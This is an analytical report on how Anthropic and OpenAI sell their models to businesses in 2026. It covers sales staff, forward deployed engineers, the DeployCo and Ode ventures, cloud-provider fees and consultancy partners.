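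Security and legal teams then review the purchase. They want to know where the insurer's data goes, how long the lab keeps it, and who pays if the model wrongly rejects a claim. These questions used to hold up Anthropic's staff. Dorfman says salespeople in Europe stayed up late chasing approvals from colleagues on the American West Coast. They now submit each question through Slack. Claude answers it if existing policy and precedent cover it, and otherwise passes it to a human along with the deal's history.

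After a customer signs, a customer success manager looks after the account and tries to spread the product to more departments. For a lab that charges by the token, this stage can bring in more revenue than the original sale. The insurer committed to spending at least $600,000 a year on tokens, but it could spend five times that.

Dorfman said that 54% of the enterprise customers Anthropic won in 2026 had come through self-service. Anthropic launched that route in January because demand had outgrown its sales team and it could not have trained new salespeople fast enough. The percentage measures the number of customers, not their spending. The five customers who provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue are very unlikely to have signed up through a self-service chatbot. Self-service plausibly handles many smaller contracts, leaving the salespeople free for the large ones.

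### OpenAI's turn to business customers

OpenAI already had a huge consumer business when it turned to enterprise sales. In late 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and told employees to focus on the core products. In March 2026 Fidji Simo, then head of OpenAI's applications business, told them to drop "side quests" and make ChatGPT and Codex more useful for work. Financial Express' *‘ChatGPT must be a productivity tool,’ OpenAI CEO tells staff* quotes her aim to "take those 900 million users and turn them into high-compute users". Someone who asks ChatGPT a few questions a week pays little or nothing, while an employer may pay hundreds of dollars a month for the agents that one programmer runs all day.

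The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year. Jacobs wrote in *OpenAI plans to double its workforce as it pivots to enterprise AI* that this meant hiring about a dozen people a day. The new jobs were mainly in engineering, research, sales and product development. Many were for "technical ambassadors", who work inside customers' organisations and help them adopt and adapt OpenAI's tools. GTMnow likens the role to customer success, because ambassadors turn a promising trial into everyday use.

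OpenAI had reason to hurry, since data from more than 50,000 customers of Ramp, a payments company, showed first-time business buyers choosing Anthropic three times as often as OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesman called it "insane" to infer market share from Ramp's card data, because large customers sign multimillion-dollar contracts without paying through such platforms. That objection is fair for the market as a whole, but Ramp's data does capture small first purchases, and many large contracts start with those.

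Jacobs also quotes an OpenAI investor who feared that the company would end up in a "no man's land" between Google's consumer reach and Anthropic's hold on businesses. Google had a further advantage in selling to companies because its cloud division already had a sales force and customers whose lawyers and security teams had approved it as a supplier. It could therefore add its Gemini models to existing contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic had to win those approvals one company at a time.

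OpenAI hired its first chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, in December 2025, according to Fortune's *Slack CEO leaves Salesforce to become OpenAI’s first revenue chief* (2025). She had run Slack, which belongs to Salesforce, the largest vendor of software for managing sales. One source told Forlini that she was always travelling to meet prospective customers, "almost like the most senior salesperson". A former employee said she had pushed for reliable, detailed reporting.

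Dresser's departure was announced on 13 August 2026, after eight months. She wrote that she had made "the difficult decision to leave" (Axios, *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence*, 2026), but Fortune's sources suggest that OpenAI let her go (Garfinkle, *OpenAI’s new revenue chief has a simple mission*, 2026).

OpenAI's other decisions that day fit the second account better. OpenAI (2026) praised Dresser for building the team, but named her successor in the same announcement and said it had partnered with a firm that recruits sales leaders. The Next Web's *OpenAI is not just replacing its revenue chief* concluded that OpenAI was unhappy with its sales organisation. A source told Axios, in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), that Brockman, who had taken charge of sales in July, wanted a leadership team that could overtake Anthropic in business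 adoption.

The successor, Dali Rajic, had been president of the cybersecurity company Wiz, which Google bought for $32 billion. Former colleagues told Forlini that he treats sales as a science. He follows a method called MEDDPICC, which three employees of the software company PTC devised in 1996. It lists eight things a salesperson should establish about a possible sale, so that managers can judge whether it will go through and forecast revenue. Applied to the insurer, they might look like this:

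| Element | What the salesperson finds out |
|---|---|
| Metrics | How much faster or cheaper claims handling would become |
| Economic buyer | Who can approve $1.5 million a year |
| Decision criteria | What the insurer will judge the model on, such as accuracy |
| Decision process | Who has to agree, and in what order |
| Paper process | Which legal and purchasing steps come before a signature |
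| Identify pain | Which problem is bad enough to act on, such as a backlog of claims |
| Champion | Who inside the insurer will argue for the purchase |
| Competition | Which alternatives the insurer is considering, including doing nothing |

Reliable forecasts are valuable to a company that books compute years ahead and hopes to list in 2027. But MEDDPICC is better suited to predicting whether a customer will sign than how many tokens it will use afterwards, and token use matters more for consumption-based revenue.

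OpenAI's sales organisation has also lost people. Kaylin Voss, who led sales in the Americas and had grouped customers by industry, such as retail and telecommunications, left after five months to return to Salesforce. Current and former employees told Forlini that the constant change was exhausting. It is too early to judge Rajic's effect on sales. He started in late August, and OpenAI's sales have since risen or stalled depending on how well its new models were received.

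### What sales targets reward

Neither lab appears to have published how it pays its salespeople or what quotas it sets. Most software companies pay account executives a salary plus commission, typically a percentage of the yearly value of the contracts they sign. Usage-based pricing complicates this, because the eventual revenue from a contract can differ greatly from its signed value.

If a lab paid 5% commission on signed contracts, the account executive who signed the insurer would earn $75,000 on its $1.5 million commitment, even if hardly anyone used the product. She would want the largest possible commitment and have little reason to care what happened after signing. If the lab paid her on usage instead, she would benefit from helping the insurer build something useful, but also from letting it waste tokens. Under either plan, she would lose money if the lab turned the customer away.

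Rajic uses "leading indicators", which are early signs of whether a new salesperson will succeed, such as the number of first meetings arranged and product demonstrations given. Recruits who fall short in the first few months lose their jobs. A former colleague of Rajic's told Forlini that the aim is a "highly predictable" sales operation. However, a salesperson can do well on these indicators with customers who never buy much.

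Anthropic expects its salespeople to follow up within 24 hours on everything they promise a customer. Claude searches emails and call records for those promises and drafts the replies. It also produces most sales forecasts by comparing each customer's token use with past patterns among similar customers, and managers check the results. Dorfman admitted that her team still spends at least ten minutes of every forecasting call discussing how to forecast. Forecasting from token use suggests that Anthropic's managers care about more than signed contracts, though it does not show what they pay salespeople for.

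### Anthropic's staff and its employment study

Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* estimates that Anthropic had 4,747 employees in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1,929 a year earlier. Anthropic's prospectus puts revenue per employee at $6.6 million over the previous twelve months, up from $1.4 million a year before, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. With revenue of about $35 billion, that implies about 5,300 employees in the autumn.

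Revenue per employee makes Anthropic look leaner than it is, because the company spends far more on compute than on staff. Its accounts don't show what the sales force costs, because they combine that spending with partner fees in a single line.

Revelio estimates that about 74% of Anthropic's employees work in North America, which leaves about 1,200 elsewhere. Northern Europe has the second-largest group. Anthropic has hired some of its salespeople from established software companies. The trade site Salesforce Ben counted nearly 50 people who had moved from Salesforce to Anthropic, mostly into sales and marketing. These recruits already know how to negotiate long contracts with large companies.

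Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic* (2026), reports that the share of employees in technical departments fell from 61% to 56% in a year. Technical hiring continued, but sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that the company tripled in size over a year. If both figures cover the same period, the number of technical staff multiplied by about 2.8 and the number of other staff by about 3.4.

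Two of the study's four authors are economists at Anthropic. The others are Nathan Wilmers, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and Regina Catipon, a data scientist at the software company Atlassian. The study combined employment records with data on AI use, productivity figures, staff surveys and 17 interviews. Deals closed per salesperson rose 1.7 times between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Contracts processed per legal employee rose 3.1 times.

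It is unclear whether Claude is responsible for the extra deals. The study gives one example of a sales representative who used AI to build a customised dashboard and sales pipeline in three to four hours. Dorfman's talk describes other uses. Every salesperson starts the day with a list of priorities that Claude compiles from emails, calls and customer records. Before a meeting, Claude writes a page on who will be there and what they care about, which used to take half an hour of research. Salespeople still make the calls themselves, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*.

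But the 1.7 figure is a simple comparison of two dates, and demand for Claude grew between them. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was 5.6 times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in the last quarter of 2025, so salespeople would probably have closed more deals even without help from AI. The self-service route may also have changed the mix of customers who reached them. And in a count of deals, a $50,000 contract counts the same as a $50 million one.

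The study's strongest comparison covers engineers, not salespeople. The researchers compared the output of 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with that of 74 colleagues who did not, Financial Express reports. The adopters went on to produce much more code. However, the engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and those with more ambitious projects may have had more reason to. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* says the researchers acknowledge this limitation. They also accept that a lab using its own models is unlike most companies. Anthropic cautioned that AI might not explain every improvement and that higher output does not prove better business results, according to People Matters' *Anthropic’s junior tech hires drop from 27% to 9%*.

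If Anthropic's sales force grew 1.5 times between those two quarters, as Revelio estimates the whole company did, the deal count implies that its total number of deals rose about 2.6 times. Revenue grew twice as much. Higher spending per customer probably explains much of the difference, and the engineers whom the labs send to work with customers have the job of increasing that spending.

### Forward deployed engineers

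A forward deployed engineer works for the vendor but spends most of their time inside a customer's organisation, building systems on the vendor's product. Palantir, an American data analysis company, invented the role. According to GTMnow, Palantir's early customers included intelligence agencies that could not fully explain what they needed, so it sent engineers to work alongside them. These engineers both sold and developed the product. When one of them built something other customers would want, Palantir turned it into a standard feature.

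For years, software investors disliked the practice of sending engineers to work with customers, because an engineer can only be in one place at a time, while a company can sell the same program to a thousand customers at little extra cost. AI models have made the practice more attractive because a general-purpose model comes with no information about the customer's business. The lab's engineers know how to get good work out of the model, and the customer's staff know where the data is, which rules apply and which department owns which system.

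According to OpenAI (2026), a typical project starts with a short study of where AI could be most valuable. The customer's managers then choose a few tasks, and the engineers build and test systems that connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools and controls. At the insurer, the engineers might link the model to the claims database, decide which claims it can approve without a human, and build a test that catches errors before each update. The analyst could not have done any of this with her own $20-a-month subscription.

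Such a system increases usage because it runs all day, whether or not an employee opens a chat window. It also makes switching to another lab harder, because the engineers have adjusted the instructions and tests to one lab's model and the staff have learned how it behaves. The insurer would have to repeat much of that work and perhaps go through another security review. In a Barron's article republished by Mint, Emma Rowand, an analyst at the investment firm Activant Capital, said the labs are competing for "operational dependency" before their models become interchangeable.

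How much this protects a lab is unclear. A careful customer can insist on a design that lets it replace the model and can keep the connections to its own data. OpenAI's engineers evidently did not prevent a disappointing model from hurting demand, since the company's sales stalled after it released GPT-6.2.

The main objection is cost. Critics told Barron's that embedded engineers pull the labs into expensive consulting work and make them less profitable than ordinary software companies. Reliable figures for the engineers' pay are hard to find, so the costs in this example are made up. If four engineers spend six months at the insurer and each costs the lab $400,000 a year, the project costs $800,000. In the third quarter, Anthropic had 42 cents of each dollar of revenue left after paying for compute. At that rate, if the lab did not charge for the engineers' time, the insurer would have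 to spend an extra $1.9 million on tokens to cover their cost, which is more than the $1.5 million a year its whole contract is worth.

Embedded engineers therefore make sense when the customer is very large, when the customer pays for the engineers' time, or when the lab can reuse what the engineers build. By reusing its engineers' work, Palantir eventually made the approach profitable enough to grow.

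Barron's estimated that the two labs had 800 forward deployed engineers in mid-November 2026, most of them hired within the previous year. Neither lab publishes a figure. Barron's used LinkedIn profiles and recent deals in which the labs bought companies with such engineers. The estimate is reasonable but could be too high or too low, because people describe their own jobs on LinkedIn, some update their profiles late, and Anthropic also uses the title "applied AI engineer" for similar work. Barron's also reported that Anthropic had fallen behind OpenAI in this area.

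Even if the count is somewhat low, these engineers can work with only a small fraction of customers. If each of the two labs' 800 engineers worked alone at a different Anthropic customer, they would cover less than 7% of the customers that spend at least $100,000 a year.

### DeployCo and Ode

In May 2026 the two labs each announced a separate company, funded largely by outside investors, to employ more of these engineers. OpenAI named its venture the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo. Anthropic's venture had no name until July, when its backers introduced it as Ode with Anthropic.

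| | DeployCo | Ode |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Announced | 11 May 2026 | 4 May 2026 |
| Initial funding | more than $4 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Leading investors | TPG, Advent, Bain Capital, Brookfield | Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman, Goldman Sachs |
| Control | OpenAI | not stated at launch |
| Companies bought | Tomoro, Northslope | Fractional AI |
| Intended customers | organisations with complex operations | mid-sized companies |

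Most of the leading investors are private equity firms, which buy companies, try to make them more profitable and sell them again. These firms can introduce the labs to the companies they own. DeployCo's investment and consulting partners back more than 2,000 businesses, according to OpenAI. Luke Morison, an analyst at Canaccord Genuity, told Barron's that this gives the ventures a ready supply of customers and a place to test their work. These ties also make early sales harder to interpret, since a company may hire DeployCo because its owner has a stake in it rather than because it is the best choice.

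OpenAI controls DeployCo through majority ownership and shares with extra votes. DeployCo was valued at $10 billion before the new investment and $14 billion after it, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026). Investors receive a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5%, and the agreement caps their profits. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* reports that OpenAI backs this guarantee for each of five years. OpenAI is also investing $500 million, with an option to add $1 billion.

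The guaranteed return of 17.5% a year makes the investment look more like an expensive loan than an ordinary stake. If investors put in the whole $4 billion at the start and the return compounded, they would be due about $9 billion after five years. The real sum is likely to be lower, because The Next Web says the money arrives over the five-year period. Most of the risk stays with OpenAI, which has to make up the difference if DeployCo's consulting work earns less than the guaranteed return. The outside money therefore doesn't resolve critics' concerns about cost.

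DeployCo has grown by buying smaller firms. Buying Tomoro added about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. Tomoro's past customers include the supermarket chain Tesco and the airline Virgin Atlantic. In July DeployCo agreed to buy Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir. The purchase took DeployCo's number of forward deployed engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

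Ode works on a smaller scale. Large consultancies already install Claude for the biggest companies, and Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) says the venture is for organisations that lack engineers of their own, such as community banks, regional health systems and mid-sized manufacturers. Its example is a group of medical practices whose doctors spend hours a day on records, billing codes and insurers' approvals. Engineers would work with the doctors and IT staff to build tools that fit their existing routines.

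Ode is built around engineers from Anthropic and Fractional AI, an engineering firm founded by Ode's chief executive, Chris Taylor, and its technology chief, Eddie Siegel. Hellman & Friedman (2026) describes Ode as a standalone company and names its investors, but not their stakes. Control of Ode will affect Anthropic's accounts because a company normally has to include the revenue and costs of any business it controls in its own results. OpenAI's accounts should therefore show what DeployCo's engineers cost. If Anthropic does not control Ode, most of the cost of Ode's engineers could stay out of Anthropic's accounts.

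### The deployment gap

Both labs justify this spending with what they call the deployment gap, the difference between what their models can do and what companies get out of them. On this view, a company that sees little benefit from AI needs better systems around the model and staff who know how to use it. The argument suits the labs, because it attributes disappointing results to poor deployment, and help with deployment is another service they can sell.

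*The GenAI Divide*, a report that MIT's Project NANDA published in July 2025, found that 95% of organisations were getting no return from their investments in generative AI. Supporters cite this statistic more often than any other. The report is based on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

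That is weak support for a claim about companies in general. The sample was small, and people who attend conferences and agree to a survey are not a random selection. The 95% figure also counts only custom-built AI tools that got beyond a trial and had a marked effect on productivity or profit as successes, so a company whose employees saved time with ordinary ChatGPT accounts could still count as a failure. Project NANDA develops technology for AI agents, and the report recommended tools of that general kind. The data is from the first half of 2025, before the coding agents that produced much of the labs' growth in 2026 were in wide use.

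The report also found that companies that worked with an outside partner got their tools into use about twice as often as companies that built them alone. This finding is less famous but more relevant to forward deployed engineers. It fits the labs' argument, although companies that hire partners may also have bigger budgets and more determined managers.

Barron's credits the engineers with helping to transform OpenAI's business. Brockman said in November that enterprise revenue had doubled in the third quarter, but he attributed this to "all the investments that we'd been making up to that date" without singling out the engineers. DeployCo was only a few months old, and GPT-6 had set off a surge in sales in September. Brockman's figure is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's other figures. Friar said business customers provided half of second-quarter revenue. If so, doubling would have raised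 enterprise revenue to $6.7 billion, or two thirds of the third quarter's $10 billion, but Brockman claimed only a majority.

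## How much of the selling is done by cloud providers and consultancies?

Cloud providers billed customers for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. In the same period, Anthropic paid at least $2.7 billion in fees to its channel partners, the companies that sell or install its models. OpenAI was tied to one cloud provider, Microsoft, until April 2026 and has since begun selling through Amazon as well. Consultancies help both labs win customers but earn their money mainly by installing the models.

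### How a sale through a cloud provider works

Most large companies already rent computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft and can buy Claude through the same account. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) explains.

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example keeps its claims database on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. One of its programmers switches on a model in Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many developers. The programmer signs in with the insurer's AWS credentials, the model runs on Amazon's infrastructure, and the cost appears on the insurer's next AWS bill. The insurer has already approved AWS as a supplier, so the lab can skip much of the legal and security review that slows a direct sale.

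The insurer may also save money. Large customers often promise to spend a minimum amount with a cloud provider in return for a discount, and AWS counts the use of OpenAI's models towards that minimum. If the insurer has promised AWS $10 million this year but is on course to use only $8.5 million, it will owe the remaining $1.5 million anyway. It can use that money to buy $1.5 million of model use through AWS at no extra cost, whereas buying the same amount directly from the lab would cost it another $1.5 million.

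For some products, the cloud provider only handles the purchase. Since 9 November, companies have been able to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT for large organisations, in Amazon's online software shop. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise now available in AWS Marketplace*, these buyers get the same features at the same time as direct customers.

The 48% figure therefore classifies sales by who bills the customer, even if someone else persuaded the customer to buy. For example, an Anthropic account executive could spend six months winning over an insurer that then pays through AWS to use up a spending commitment there.

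### What the cloud providers charge

Sales through cloud providers made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to Financial Express. The share has barely changed since, so Anthropic's direct sales have recently grown about as fast as its cloud sales.

Reuters calculated in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) that Amazon and Google kept about $351 million of the $2.16 billion they sold in 2025, or 16%. The other fees in this table come from the yearly increases Anthropic disclosed.

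| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales through cloud providers | $0.12 billion | $2.16 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Share of Anthropic's revenue | 32% | 47% | 48% |
| Fees to channel partners | about $0.01 billion | $0.35 billion | at least $2.7 billion |
| Fees per dollar of cloud sales | about 8 cents | 16 cents | about 35 cents |

The 2024 rate is uncertain because The Information, a technology news site, put the cloud providers' cut that year at only $1.3 million. The 2026 rate could be somewhat too high, since other partners may have received part of the fees.

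Anthropic's spending on "sales, marketing, and partnerships" rose from $120 million in the first half of 2025 to $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly because of these fees rather than a larger sales force. *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors this spending consists mainly of partner fees. Partner fees rose by $2.7 billion and marketing and advertising by $273 million, which leaves roughly $0.1 billion of the increase for everything else, including any salaries counted in the total. The cloud providers' charges for computing are reported separately.

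If the 2025 share and rate had still applied, cloud providers would have handled 47% of the half-year's $16.29 billion, or $7.7 billion, and their fees, at 16 cents per dollar, would have been about $1.2 billion. The actual fees were more than twice that. They also exceeded the $1.9 billion that Anthropic had forecast for all of 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* (2026) repeats that forecast from The Information.

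The most likely explanation is the way Amazon calculates its cut. People familiar with Anthropic's finances told The Information that Amazon received about half of the gross profit on Claude sales through AWS, which is the revenue left after the cost of running the model. Suppose a customer spends $100 and running the model costs $68. Amazon and Anthropic each get $16, half of the remaining $32. If a more efficient model cuts the running cost to $30, each gets $35, so Amazon's fee more than doubles under the same terms.

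Those running costs are made up to match the two fee rates, but real costs moved in the same direction. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had 12 cents of each revenue dollar left after the cost of serving customers, and a year later it had 85 cents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Under a profit split, Anthropic keeps all the savings from a model that is cheaper to run on direct sales, but only half of them on sales through AWS.

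The fees are also relevant to the dispute over Anthropic's accounting. Net accounting, which excludes the fees from revenue, would have reduced Anthropic's revenue by about 8% in 2025 and about 17% in the first half of 2026. A source gave Axios a range of 6% to 10%, which fits 2025 but now looks too low. The 27% claimed by OpenAI's Denise Dresser still looks too high.

### Partners that are also investors, suppliers, customers and rivals

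Anthropic's prospectus describes the cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". This table's figures for Amazon and Google come mostly from Hindustan Times, and those for Microsoft's investments come from Lu's Chinese-language *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (2026).

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Claude and OpenAI's models | Claude | Claude and OpenAI's models |
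| Investor | about $18 billion in Anthropic, and a $50 billion pledge to OpenAI | about $23 billion in Anthropic | $11.9 billion in OpenAI, and a stake in Anthropic |
| Supplier of compute to Anthropic | at least $110 billion | at least $121.3 billion | at least $44.9 billion |
| Customer of Anthropic | uses Claude in several products | yes, according to the prospectus | yes, according to the prospectus |
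| Rival | its own models | Gemini | its MAI models |

Each role gives the cloud provider some power over Anthropic. As sellers, the providers can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms while setting prices for their own models. Anthropic warned investors that the providers might give their own products better placement, lower prices or stronger sales incentives. It also said the relationships could affect its access to compute and had already attracted antitrust authorities' attention.

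The $100 sale shows why Amazon might be tempted to sell its own model instead. With running costs of $30, Amazon receives $30 for computing and a $35 fee. If the customer chose Amazon's own model at the same price, Amazon would keep the whole $100. AWS also has little reason to be loyal to any one developer. It offers more than a hundred models, and its head of partnerships, Ruba Borno, says in *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* (Haranas, 2026) that no single model suits every task.

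Amazon's investment in Anthropic, however, gives it a reason to support Claude's sales. Amazon reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income in the second quarter of 2026, mostly from its Anthropic stake. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Amazon's gain on Anthropic in a single quarter exceeded its income from advertising. By comparison, Anthropic's partners together earned about $2.7 billion in fees over six months. With that much at stake, Amazon would be foolish to damage Claude's sales on purpose. But these are paper gains, and the staff who sell Bedrock presumably have targets for cloud revenue, not for Anthropic's share price.

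The investors' formal control over Anthropic is limited. Strategic partners hold most of its non-voting Class N shares, according to the prospectus. Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each investor can waive its own cap. In October, Amazon held roughly 9%, plus notes that could convert into another 11%, and Google held at least 6.6%.

Google and Amazon have more leverage over Anthropic through contracts than through votes. Google has promised Anthropic another $20 billion if it meets performance targets. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google's funding depends on Anthropic's revenue and Amazon's on computing capacity. Google's own sales of Claude therefore help determine whether Anthropic qualifies for the money. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts,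 so outsiders can't tell how hard they are to meet.

Amazon is also a customer, and it may soon cut back. Its coding agent Kiro, its workplace assistant Quick and its Alexa for Shopping tool all rely on Claude. Gizmodo, citing The Information, reports that Amazon will pay by the token from 2027 under a renegotiated contract, which would raise its bills considerably, and that it is looking for alternatives.

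### OpenAI's move beyond Microsoft

OpenAI depended much less than Anthropic on sales through cloud providers in 2025. If OpenAI's $303 million of revenue from Microsoft was a 20% share of Azure's sales of OpenAI models, those sales came to about $1.5 billion. Counted in full, they would make up about 11% of OpenAI's sales, compared with 47% for Anthropic.

Microsoft's exclusive rights were one reason. Dresser told staff in an April 2026 memo that the partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", and that for many this was Amazon's Bedrock, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Touts Amazon Partnership in Shift Away From Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI had already agreed a deal with Amazon in February. Amazon promised to invest $50 billion, $35 billion of it subject to conditions, and AWS became the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's product for managing teams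 of agents. Microsoft considered suing both companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring*.

Microsoft and OpenAI settled the matter on 27 April with new terms, which OpenAI (2026) published:

- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, but they normally appear on Azure first.
- Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, though no longer exclusively.
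- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue.
- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total.

*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI's payment rate remains 20% and that the companies did not disclose the cap.

OpenAI now appears to earn nothing when Microsoft sells its models to an Azure customer under that licence, which gives it a strong reason to steer business customers to its own sales staff or to Amazon. On a sale through AWS, OpenAI may still have to pay both Amazon's fee and, until the cap is reached, Microsoft's share.

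Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to 30 September, about 11% of its total revenue, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). OpenAI's entire revenue that quarter was also about $10 billion. A 20% share of that would be $2 billion, so most of what Microsoft received was presumably payment for computing power.

AWS began offering OpenAI's models, Codex and a service for building agents the day after the new terms, at first to a limited group of customers. On 1 December OpenAI (2026) said that its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other developer's. It gave no sales figures, and its models had started from zero there, which makes fast growth easier. Anthropic had a large lead on Bedrock, where more than 100,000 customers were running Claude, according to a spring report in TechRepublic, *Amazon Deepens Anthropic Partnership, Eyeing Up to $25B as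 Claude Demand Surges*.

That lead may be hard to defend. The insurer's programmer can now try Claude and GPT side by side in the same service, under the same security controls and on the same bill. Switching would still take some work, but the insurer would not need a new supplier.

### Consultancies

A consultancy sells its own labour. It might charge the insurer $2 million to redesign claims handling around Claude, and the insurer would then buy tokens separately, either from Anthropic or through its cloud account. The lab gains a customer with a working system without employing the people who built it.

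Anthropic launched its Claude Partner Network in March 2026 and committed an initial $100 million for the year to pay for training, technical certification and joint marketing. *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the network had more than 100 partners by July, including Accenture, Cognizant, Slalom and Caylent. By the end of September, more than 150,000 people at over 4,000 organisations held a certificate. That is almost 190 certificate holders for every forward deployed engineer at the two labs, although a certificate doesn't show that its holder has installed Claude.

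Caylent, a consultancy that specialises in AWS, for example, set up a separate unit for Anthropic work, and its staff went from about 100 certificates to more than 1,300 within the year. Its chief executive, Val Henderson, told Haranas that Anthropic was introducing it to more customers. The two companies evidently send each other leads, which makes it hard to say which of them made a given sale.

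Larger firms are often customers as well as partners. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and PwC uses it internally and builds it into work for clients, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. PwC says one insurance underwriting process now takes 10 days instead of 10 weeks. PwC profits from selling such projects, so its figure is more marketing than independent evidence.

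OpenAI has a similar programme, the OpenAI Partner Network, with a $150 million investment. Haranas (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s New AWS Director On ‘Significant’ Codex, ChatGPT And Bedrock Opportunity* that it was open to firms of all sizes by August. Accenture and PwC work with both labs, so neither lab can count on them to recommend its model.

Both programmes cost far less than the cloud channel. Anthropic's $100 million for a whole year is less than 4% of the fees it paid to channel partners in six months. Consultancies may influence far more revenue than this spending suggests, because Anthropic records sales they helped to win as direct or cloud sales.

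### Is the reach worth the price?

Anthropic argues that it reaches more customers through the three cloud providers than any single company could easily reach by itself. As a rough comparison, the $2.7 billion in fees every six months would pay for 13,500 salespeople at a hypothetical cost of $400,000 each per year. That is two and a half times Anthropic's whole staff. Those salespeople still could not offer the insurer a way to use up its AWS commitment.

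But the fee continues for as long as the customer buys through the cloud provider, even when no more selling is needed. If serving costs are the same in both channels, Anthropic has about 85 cents of each dollar left from a direct customer and about 50 cents from a cloud customer. On a $1.5 million contract, the difference is $525,000 a year. That is a good price for a customer Anthropic would never have found, but not for one its own staff had already won. Anthropic would gain most by moving its largest cloud customers to direct contracts, but those customers are likely to have large cloud spending commitments to use up.

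Labs also lose some contact with their customers. Employees who use Claude through Bedrock sign in to AWS, and AWS bills their employer. Anthropic therefore has less information when it decides whom to call or tries to forecast a customer's spending.

The same gap makes it harder to check who is using a model. In a direct sale, the lab can ask for identity documents, compare them with the payment details and close the account if the customer breaks its rules. In a cloud sale, the provider knows the account holder, and the lab may have to rely on the provider's checks. A customer that has built the model into its own product may be the only company that knows the end users. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in roughly $2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic has to identify such customers before it can block them, and a banned customer could try to return through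 a cloud account in another name.

Labs can still apply stricter checks when they sell through a cloud provider. OpenAI now offers GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, through AWS, but only to eligible customers. A lab can check a few specialised buyers with little trouble, but checking more than 100,000 Bedrock customers this way would take away much of the convenience that brought them there.

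## How do established software companies compete with the labs?

Established software companies are adding AI to products their customers already pay for, and they control outside agents' access to the data in those products. Their sales have kept growing, with Microsoft's revenue up 19% in the three months to September 2026 and Salesforce's up 13% in the three months to October. But the labs are growing much faster, and investors doubt that software vendors can keep charging per user once agents do more of the work.

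### What the established vendors already have

A large company keeps its official records in a few big programs, called systems of record. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example uses Salesforce for customer records, SAP for accounts and purchasing, ServiceNow for requests to its IT department, and Microsoft 365 (or Google Workspace) for email and documents. To replace any of them, the insurer would have to move years of records, rebuild connections to its other software, retrain staff and satisfy its auditors.

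The software also enforces rules about who can see and change those records. For example, it may let claims handlers but not salespeople read a customer's medical report, and a large payment may need a second approval. An agent that got around those rules could leak the report or make the payment without approval. Salesforce (2026) therefore stresses that ChatGPTforce, its new product with OpenAI, follows the permissions and approvals a customer has set up.

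Like Google's cloud division, these vendors also have large sales forces and customers who approved them as suppliers years ago.

Long contracts give the vendors time to respond. Salesforce had $65.3 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of October. SAP had a €77 billion backlog of cloud contracts at the end of 2025, according to Industriemagazin's *Wie SAP mit der Palantir-Methode sein Geschäftsmodell retten will*. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue* reports that Microsoft's backlog was $677 billion. But part of that backlog is for computing power that the labs have agreed to rent, including at least $44.9 billion from Anthropic.

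### Why agents threaten pricing by the seat

The labs want their agents to work across all of this software. To handle a claim, an agent might read the customer's email in Outlook, look up the policy in Salesforce, check past payments in SAP and draft a reply. It often connects to each program through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The employee gives instructions to Claude or ChatGPT and may never open the other programs.

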